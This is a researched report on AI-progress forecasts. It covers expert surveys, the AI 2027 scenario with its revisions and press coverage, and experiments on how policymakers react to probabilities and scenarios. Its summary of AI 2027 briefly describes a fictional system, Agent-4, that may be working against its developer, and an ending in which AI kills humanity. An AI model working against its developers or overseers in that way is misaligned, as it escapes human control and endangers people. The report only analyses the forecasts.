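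The AI specialists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The economists' figure was almost the same, at 61%.

Every group thought rapid progress the least likely, so these respondents did not just give each scenario a third. But partition dependence could still have pulled their answers towards equal shares, which would have raised the figure for rapid progress. Testing this would require giving another group a different set of scenarios, for example one with a separate category for a stall. As it was, anyone who expected a stall had to choose the slow scenario as the closest option.

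### Reading the panel's numbers

The 23% from 2025 and the 14% from the later survey come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show a trend. An official who compared them might wrongly conclude that experts had become more doubtful about rapid progress. The best evidence of a change comes from asking the same people the same question again, and it points the other way. In both 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This small increase concerned AI's effect on society in 2040, not its abilities in 2030.

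Individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the AI specialists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. A reader who took their average of 38% as the profession's shared view would misdescribe most of its members. The groups agreed more closely about rapid progress. The middle half of the economists gave it between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 5% and 15%. In the panel's first surveys, Murphy and colleagues traced about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

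The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They then removed those who did not fit their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, which favors careful answers but probably discouraged busy people, even though it paid $100 an hour. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group they had invited for their fame. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but the researchers made no such adjustment for the AI specialists.

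The Forecasting Research Institute doubts how well experts forecast AI. In late 2025, its panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a new model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress, and adds that experts and superforecasters had also forecast too low on three earlier tests. A reader's comment under the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model's 33% meant five correct answers.

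Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined a survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The participants mostly worked in AI and expected very advanced systems by 2040. Their median forecasts for 2025 were largely right on five tests related to AI research. An official could take this as a reason to move some probability from slow to rapid progress. How much to move is unclear, because the rapid scenario requires far more than the skills a programming test measures.

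The survey's probabilities can't be applied to the British or OECD sets either. Its rapid scenario requires very capable robots, while Take-Off requires AI to outperform experts at cognitive tasks, and in the OECD's Progress Accelerates most robots still lag behind people. An economist who expected AI to surpass every office worker by 2030, but robots to remain clumsy, might reasonably choose the survey's moderate scenario. The 14% could therefore be too low for Take-Off, even if it were right for the scenario the economists read.

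Probabilities for the scenarios would also resolve less uncertainty than a ministry might hope. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-term economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do, and less from views of how soon it would arrive. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% range for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. The share was about 62% in 2025, so the top of the range means almost no change and the bottom means a fall of about a quarter.

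An official can use a forecast of what would follow from a given scenario without accepting anyone's probability for the scenario itself, which avoids part of the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round in which the panel estimated the chances of events such as large losses from cybercrime, in many cases under specific scenarios for AI progress.

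### How policymakers handle stated probabilities

Publishing probabilities helps only if policymakers take them in. Valentina Bosetti, Elke Weber and colleagues tested this at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, 2017). They asked negotiators and other policymakers how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three randomly chosen formats, and then asked again.

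The policymakers moved towards the forecasts but gave them less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved further when the summary showed each model's result as well as the overall range. Students on European business courses started from similar beliefs but ended up closer to the forecasts, and the format made no difference to them. Testing only students would have missed both the policymakers' resistance and the format that reduced it, which is a good reason to be careful with the many student experiments in this field.

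If officials treated an AI survey in the same way, an official who first gave rapid progress a 40% chance and then read the economists' estimate of 14% would end up above 27%, the midpoint. This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because she might know that experts had underestimated earlier progress, just as some negotiators may have had reasons to doubt the climate models.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development-bank workshops. Participants estimated the effect of an aid programme, saw the results of a study and revised their estimates. They responded more strongly to results that were better than they had expected than to worse ones, and they gave too little weight to how precise the results were. A policymaker who gave as little weight to precision in AI forecasts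 would react to "14%" in much the same way whether the experts mostly agreed or disagreed widely. The stronger response to good news is harder to apply to AI, because ministers would differ on whether rapid progress is good news.

Policymakers also seem to prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Loïc Berger and Bosetti offered them bets of both kinds at the same Paris conference and found that they generally preferred known odds (*Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, 2020). People with this preference would rather draw from a bag of balls they know is half red and half black than from one with an unknown mix. A policymaker who dislikes an unweighted scenario set for the same reason might use any percentage she can find, even one estimated for a different question.

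*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, offers some support to both sides of the climate dispute. It describes an experiment in which some national security professionals received numerical probabilities and others received verbal ones. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering more information, contrary to the common fear that numbers create false confidence. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. A government that wants probabilities for AI scenarios may therefore do better to get them from forecasters whose accuracy it can check than to ask each official for her own.

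## How a single dated story is read as a prediction

Most publishers of AI scenarios present several futures side by side. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, instead tells one story month by month, with two possible endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, people stay in control.

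The authors described the story as one of many possible futures, but also as their best guess, and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". On a podcast for the legal and policy site Lawfare, Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast". Reading it as a prediction is therefore partly right, but readers are wrong to think that the authors were confident about the year or expected most of the events to happen as described.

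The authors' posts are good evidence of what they meant, and headlines show how journalists described the story, but neither shows what officials concluded from it. The psychological evidence comes from experiments on students, householders and professional forecasters. None of these experiments concerned AI, so they can only suggest how a ministry might react.

### What the year meant

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread her probability over many years. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which she thinks the chance reaches 50%. An 80% range leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%. These invented figures for the arrival of AGI show how far apart the three can be:

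| Arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 76% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 90% |
| After 2050 or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode) is 2027, but there is an 84% chance that it will not arrive that year. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2030, so the median is three years later than the mode. The 80% range runs from 2027 to 2050. The distribution is skewed because AGI can arrive only a year or two before 2027 but could arrive many decades after it.

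A writer with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027, her most likely year, or in 2030, her median. A reader who saw only the 2027 story might take that year for her median, which would be three years too early.

*AI 2027* also described faster progress than some of its contributors expected. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, begins its answer to whether the team really expected such speed with "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 at the time. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the accompanying timelines forecast, expected the first major step, a superhuman coder, to take about three times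 as long as the other forecasters did.

Readers who followed AI closely noticed the difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hosts a critique called *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It estimates that a median version of the story would reach the loss of human control in 2030 or 2031. Its author also doubted that more than one person associated with the project expected things to move as fast as the story. In the comments under the critique on the forum LessWrong, someone whose median was late 2028 also did not expect that speed, but still considered the story's path of AI progress close to the most likely one.

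A note added to the opening of *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* acknowledges that the authors had not reported the old medians very prominently, which partly excuses policymakers who came away with only the year in the title.

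### Why a detailed story can seem likely

Adding a detail to a story cannot make the whole story more probable. If ten events each have an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten events, including a protest by 10,000 people in Washington and a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026.

People often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland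 and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

The invasion gave the analysts a reason to think the break might happen. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* could do the same for an official who is asked whether the American government will take control of an AI company. She might think a takeover unlikely until she reads how it could happen.

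The analysts never saw both versions, but seeing them together does not always prevent the error. In the same paper, 142 students read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Some critics suspect that participants take "probable" to mean something like "believable". Wording does affect how often people make the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. An adviser could use the same wording with a minister and ask in how many of 100 possible futures the memo would leak.

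Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did (Carroll 1978). Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found the same effect when people imagined being arrested or winning a contest. They also had salespeople ask some householders in Arizona to imagine enjoying cable television, and give others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

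Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In an experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), students read about an invented disease. Compared with students who only read about it, those who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

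*AI 2027* is easier to picture than a slow spread of office software over twenty years, partly because Alexander rewrote it several times to make it more engaging, as Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview. An official who had read only *AI 2027* might therefore overestimate the likelihood of its path for reasons unrelated to the evidence. However, most of the experiments concerned a single event and took minutes, whereas officials have time to change their minds and colleagues who may disagree.

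### How officials and the press described it

In a May 2025 interview, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance did not name the paper, but Kokotajlo had recently been Douthat's guest. This is the best first-hand evidence that a senior politician read the story, but it doesn't show whether Vance expected the events to happen, or in which year.

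In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, argues that the United States has built its entire national AI policy around the idea of imminent AGI. He also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. This account of Krishnan's reaction is second-hand, and Marcus does not identify a decision that anyone based on the AI 2027 story.

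Marcus was responding to a November 2025 post in which Kokotajlo put AGI at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Kokotajlo had revised his probabilities for when AGI would arrive, so "postponed" is misleading because it implies that a date had been set.

More reports followed in January 2026, after the authors released a new forecasting model. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In Croatia, Bug reported in the headline *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by that year. In Hungary, Qubit announced in *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) that the end of the world had to be put off because AI wasn't advancing fast enough. Even in the story's race ending, humanity isn't killed until the 2030s.

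Some articles were more careful than their headlines. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, explains that 2027 was an estimate of the most likely date and that some members of the team expected a later one. It then gives 2027 alongside the new forecast of 2034 for superintelligence.

The comparison exaggerates the change. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the old mode, or most likely date, with the new model's output at its median settings. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates came from Lifland's settings at the time. Readers of the summary saw a seven-year delay, while Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

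### Estimates that moved in both directions

The medians of both forecasters moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table shows their medians for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
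| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had completed longer software tasks than the team expected, and the team now thought the length of these tasks was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. His estimate is a judgement, and different judgements can move the dates a lot. According to METR, changing one setting in the team's December 2025 model could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

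People tend to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. In *Forecasting Forecasts: The Trend Effect* (2015), Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen showed participants an earlier and a current forecast of the same event. If the probability had risen, participants expected the next forecast to be higher still. They also thought the event was more likely than did participants who saw the same current probability after a fall. The experiments did not involve officials or AI, but an official who read about a "delay" in January 2026 might well have expected another one.

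This is usually a mistake, because a good forecaster updates her forecast as soon as she learns something relevant. If she gives an event 30% today but is sure she will say 40% next month, she should say 40% now. The possible increases and decreases in her next revision should roughly balance, when each is weighted by its likelihood and size.

Estimated dates are a partial exception, because they move later when AGI doesn't arrive. Suppose 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI in the invented distribution above. The forecaster removes those two years and scales up the remaining 76% to make 100%. Her mode moves from 2027 to 2028 and her median from 2030 to 2032, though she has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. She may also become less certain, because evidence of slower progress can spread the remaining probability over more distant years, as one of the forecasters explains in a comment exchange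 on the AI Futures Project's blog.

A longer record makes the 2025 trend look less important. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070, judging from his answer to a related question at the time. By the end of 2022, it had fallen to 2027. Anyone who had extended that trend would have expected AGI by about the middle of 2023.

In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates and clarified that their forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A government that can slow AI down should therefore not read the dates as a forecast of what will happen regardless of its actions.

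The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They counted an AI researcher as superhuman if a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

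The team relied heavily on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even in the team's most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of AI causing that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. They published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling.

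The post's full title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" but leaves out the probabilities and the assumption about a slowdown. An official who sees only the title could make the same mistake as the readers of the January headlines, though this time the wording is the authors' own. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and considers a plan bad if it either rules out 2027 or fails when AI takes longer.

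### How the authors graded their story

Because the story has dates and numbers, people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. They averaged the results by category, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a less central sign of progress.

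They then used the pace to adjust the dates. In the story, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the speed, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, which means late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

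By August 2026 they estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. In November they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. The two figures measure different things, and a reader could conclude from the first alone that the story was running late, or from the second alone that it was running early.

The story's descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and few people used those sold as personal assistants. The race between American companies was closer than in the story, with the leader up to two months ahead instead of three to nine. The story was less accurate about the middle of 2026. In it, China merges its AI projects under state direction, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that this had apparently not happened.

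A single figure for pace doesn't show which parts of a story were wrong. Events can move at 75% of the predicted speed while the story is still wrong about which countries are racing, and a foreign ministry would care more about that error. The authors also graded their own predictions. They had based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, so success in those years is weak evidence about 2027, when the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. Some of the story's most important claims, such as what goals an AI system has, are hard to grade at all.

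### Whether the concrete form is worth the risk

*AI 2027* argues that writing out a whole future exposed questions and connections that its authors had missed. They tried out possible events in about 25 tabletop exercises, got comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios so that critics could show where they thought the story went wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland admits that vague claims are safer, but he considers specific hypotheses valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

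Kokotajlo can point to one earlier success, a less detailed scenario from 2021 that, by the team's account, anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The concrete form also attracts attention. A vice-president probably would not have read a table of percentiles, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* for helping people notice important questions.

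Marcus calls the story a work of fiction and thinks the reasoning for how fast its events happen is weak. He also thinks stories like this help AI companies raise money. He gives it a very small chance of coming true exactly as written, but so would its authors, who expect the real future to be quite different in many ways. They disagree instead about whether a story that is almost certainly wrong in its details is a good guide to the broad direction of events.

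MIRI's critique calls the story "unrealistically smooth" because the real world will include wars, scandals and other surprises. Adding a particular surprise would make the story feel more realistic but less likely to come true. Most surprises would also delay AI on balance, so leaving them all out makes the story too fast. A second story set around the median would have helped with this. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have shown a range of futures.

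An experiment could test whether the story format misleads officials. One group would read the story, a second would read the same claims as a table of probabilities, and a third would read both. Each official would then estimate the chance of AGI in 2027 and by 2035, and list what their department should prepare for. If those who read only the story overestimated the chance of AGI in 2027 but listed more useful preparations, publishers would have good reason to keep the story and print the table beside it.

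Benchmark scores alone can't settle whether the story is right about speed. Epoch AI points out that people who expect the same scores can still disagree about how much those scores reveal about human-level AI. Records of real work are better evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* projected. The length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the story implied.

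This appears to contradict the METR estimate behind the November forecast, but METR was studying Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. The two companies may be advancing at different speeds, or one of the measurements may be misleading. An outside evaluator could help show which by checking the same kinds of records of real tasks from both companies.

The outcome at the end of 2027 will be less conclusive than the title suggests. A forecaster with the invented distribution above would be wrong about her most likely year 84 times out of 100 even if all her probabilities were right. The November forecast is easier to test because it put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 above 50%. If none appears and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that would count against the forecast, though a 60% forecast should still fail four times in ten.

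## Whether seeing several scenarios changes decisions

Publishers usually offer several scenarios, rather than one story or forecast, in the hope that readers will make better decisions. Researchers can test fairly easily whether scenarios change decisions. Showing that the new decisions are better is much harder, because researchers would have to know what the right decision was, and for a thirty-year investment that won't be clear for decades.

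*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) mentions a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But companies that were already stronger may be more likely to do such planning, so company records don't settle whether seeing several scenarios changes decisions.

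The best evidence comes from experiments. Several tested students, and one group of experiments included government transport planners. None of the experiments described here used scenarios about AI. These experiments can show how people tend to react to a set of scenarios, but not how strongly officials would react to a set about AI.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

A forecast shows officials which outcome is most probable, but officials who read scenarios without probabilities may pay more attention to the worst one. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested how this affects decisions. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that had to meet several objectives despite a lot of uncertainty. All participants used software that encouraged them to explore many options. One version presented the uncertainty as scenarios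 and the other as forecasts, which were best-estimate probabilities according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's description of the project.

Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, meaning one that performs acceptably across all the scenarios considered, though it may be best in none. The researchers think this was largely because these participants paid more attention to worst-case futures.

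Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a fishery's income, in millions of pounds, depends on the quota and on what happens to the fish:

| | Stock stays healthy | Stock collapses |
|---|---|---|
| High quota | 100 | 10 |
| Low quota | 70 | 60 |

If a forecast gives an 80% chance that the fish stock stays healthy, the high quota earns 82 million on average and the low quota 68 million, so someone reading the forecast might well choose the high quota. A reader who sees only two scenarios is more likely to notice that the high quota could leave the fishing towns with 10 million instead of 60 million, and to choose the low quota.

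The low quota earns more on average only if the chance of a collapse is above 37.5%. Choosing it means earning less on average if the 80% figure is reliable, but it is easy to defend if experts disagree about whether the chance of a collapse is 20% or 50%. Planning for AI is closer to the second situation, which is a reason to think officials would often benefit from paying more attention to worst cases.

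The experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a forecast with a prominent description of the worst case would have worked just as well. Robert Lempert, one of the researchers, had long argued for robust policies, so the result would be more convincing if other researchers repeated the experiment.

Readers also see only the worst cases that the publisher includes. For example, an official who prepared for the worst of the first five British scenarios would not have prepared for the more radical wildcards.

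### Transport experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues came closer to real government planning by running workshops at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal transportation agency in the United States. The agencies invited people who knew the region's freight transport well, including company executives, government planners and military staff. The head of each agency told participants that the agency would consider their views in its long-term planning.

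Before seeing any scenario, the experts at the state department and the port said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as highways and rail lines, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario. The experts read their scenarios at home, discussed them in groups at the workshop, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that scenario. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, they watched videos about every scenario, compared the groups' votes, and answered the questions a third time.

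Working with one scenario shifted people's opinions towards that scenario. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements changed. Of the changed judgements, 63% became more favourable to an investment when the group had rated it useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had rated it wasteful. A labour ministry team that spent a morning on Transformation Economy, the British scenario with large-scale job losses, might similarly end up favouring retraining more than a team that spent the morning on Slow Burn.

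Experts who had been certain at the start changed only a little over a third of their judgements, compared with 71% of all judgements at the port. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone already completely certain of a recommendation can't become more certain when a scenario supports it.

Seeing all the scenarios had almost no effect on average confidence, which went from 81.1% to 81.4% at the port. At the state department, experts were highly certain of 158 of their 343 judgements before the workshop and 157 after it. But more than half of those judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the confidence behind it, and the number of recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94.

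At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to carry out specific projects. The most flexible was to set money aside for, say, border crossings without yet choosing the projects. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The share for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%, a small enough rise that it could be due to chance.

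The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no control group, because the agencies ran the workshops to get expert advice on which investments to prioritize. Some experts would probably have changed their answers after any day of discussion with well-informed colleagues, or just because they were answering the same question again. A fairer test would give half the experts the same discussion without scenarios.

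The analysis also has weaknesses. The experts whose opinions the researchers were measuring were the same people who voted on which investments were useful. An expert persuaded by a colleague that a rail line was a good idea might have voted for it and recommended it whatever her scenario contained. The significance test also treated the 351 choices about flexibility as independent, although they came from only 27 people, which may make the shift look more certain than it was.

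### Phone sales and the latest week

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports that scenarios can also make decisions worse. The researchers asked 68 business students at Bilkent University to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets, using charts of the previous 20 weeks. They had generated the figures at random around an average of 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast for every product was 125. The students also decided how many of each product to make, up to a total of 750.

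One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. For one phone, good reviews might raise demand, while a dispute with a supplier might lower it. The wording was mild for one group and strong for the other. The results were:

| Group | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) | Rated usefulness of scenarios for forecasting, out of 5 |
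|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 23 | 16.9 | 665 | – |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 | 4.38 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 | 4.25 |

The students who read scenarios made forecast errors about 40% larger than those of students who saw only the charts. A commercial forecasting program given only the past figures was off by 10.7 units on average.

People who forecast from a chart tend to give too much weight to the latest point. For products with fairly steady demand, students without scenarios raised their forecast by about 1.1 units for every unit that the last week's demand was above average, while students with scenarios raised it by about 1.5 units. Because demand was random, the last week should have made no difference. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students who saw a recent rise believed the best case and discounted the worst case, and that those who saw a fall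 did the reverse. They inferred this from the pattern of errors, since they did not record which scenario each student relied on.

The poorer forecasts seem to explain the poorer production plans. When the researchers substituted the program's forecasts and made each plan use the full capacity, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The evidence on production is still weaker than the evidence on forecasts. The researchers told students that making too many and making too few had different costs, but gave no figures, so the students couldn't know which plan was best.

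The strength of the wording made no significant difference. One scenario mentioned "slightly higher demand" and its stronger version said that the company strongly expected even higher demand, but the forecasts were about equally poor. If officials also find it hard to turn adjectives into numbers, a publisher can't rely on words such as "severe" to show how much worse one AI scenario is than another.

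The largest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that these scenarios could not improve the forecast. The figures were random whatever the reviewers or the supplier did, so paying attention to the scenarios could only make the students' forecasts worse. A good AI scenario may tell an official something useful that she hadn't considered, such as how job losses could reduce consumer spending. The finding applies best to officials who have both a reliable trend and a vivid story.

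### Giving up a strategy that used to work

Scenarios may help more when circumstances change and people have to abandon a familiar plan. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) studied this with a multi-round business simulation where players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, which made them more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less when a player had been very successful with the old strategy.

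A ministry that handled earlier waves of automation well might therefore be among the least likely to change its approach after reading AI scenarios. The comparison with a game is loose, because a game has a winning strategy and players see their results after each round.

These players also imagined the futures themselves, whereas most officials read other people's scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues mention research in which people who generated their own scenarios found them more plausible and were less overconfident. But writing scenarios doesn't always make people more open-minded, as the NASA leaders' retreat in 2006 showed.

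### Confidence and self-rated decisions

Advocates of scenario planning often expect it to reduce overconfidence, but most of the evidence is discouraging. In Paul Schoemaker's experiments, business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology students became more confident. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group and because his students were more familiar with what they were forecasting, such as profit margins.

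Other experiments with sales charts also give little support to the idea that scenarios make people more cautious. Goodwin and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all three of their groups. The students' answers implied that weekly demand typically varied by about 5 or 6 units, but the true standard deviation was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. Goodwin and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

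The experiments disagree partly because they measured confidence in different things. The transport experts rated their confidence in a recommendation, while the students in the other experiments forecast numbers. An official can become less sure how fast AI will advance and remain just as sure that her ministry should fund a safety regulator, because the regulator would be useful in every scenario she has read. Unchanged confidence in a decision therefore doesn't prove that the scenarios failed.

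Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different error, framing bias. People often choose differently when the same facts are described in different words. For example, an official might approve a retraining course if she hears that 70% of its students find work, but reject it if she hears that 30% do not. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools.

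According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students in that experiment rated the quality of their own decisions. These ratings are weak evidence, because people who have put effort into an exercise have a reason to believe it was worthwhile, and they can't see what they would have decided without it. Such ratings were misleading in the phone experiment, where students gave the scenarios more than 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, although the group without scenarios had forecast better.

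The result on framing is stronger because researchers can measure the bias by comparing people's choices under each description rather than asking what they thought of the exercise. It still doesn't show that scenario planning improves decisions in general. High scores on the feedback forms that officials fill in after a scenario workshop show that they liked the workshop, but don't show that it improved their decisions.

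### Why the results appear to conflict

The experiments compared scenarios with different alternatives and judged decisions by different standards:

| Experiment | What scenarios were compared with | Main result | Standard for a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Forecasts | Robust strategies chosen more often | Performance over the full range of uncertainty |
| Phadnis and colleagues | The same experts' earlier answers | Average confidence unchanged; choices of the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% | None |
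| Goodwin and colleagues | No scenarios | Forecast errors about 40% larger | Closeness to a known average |
| Meissner and Wulf | Traditional planning tools | Less framing bias and better decisions | Participants' own ratings of quality |
| Healey and Hodgkinson | No scenario exercise | More switches to a new strategy | A known winning strategy |

The same habit could explain the seemingly contradictory results of the fishery and phone experiments. Scenarios may make people think more about extremes. That would help in the fishery experiment, where a good decision had to survive an extreme, and do harm in the phone experiment, where the right answer was the average.

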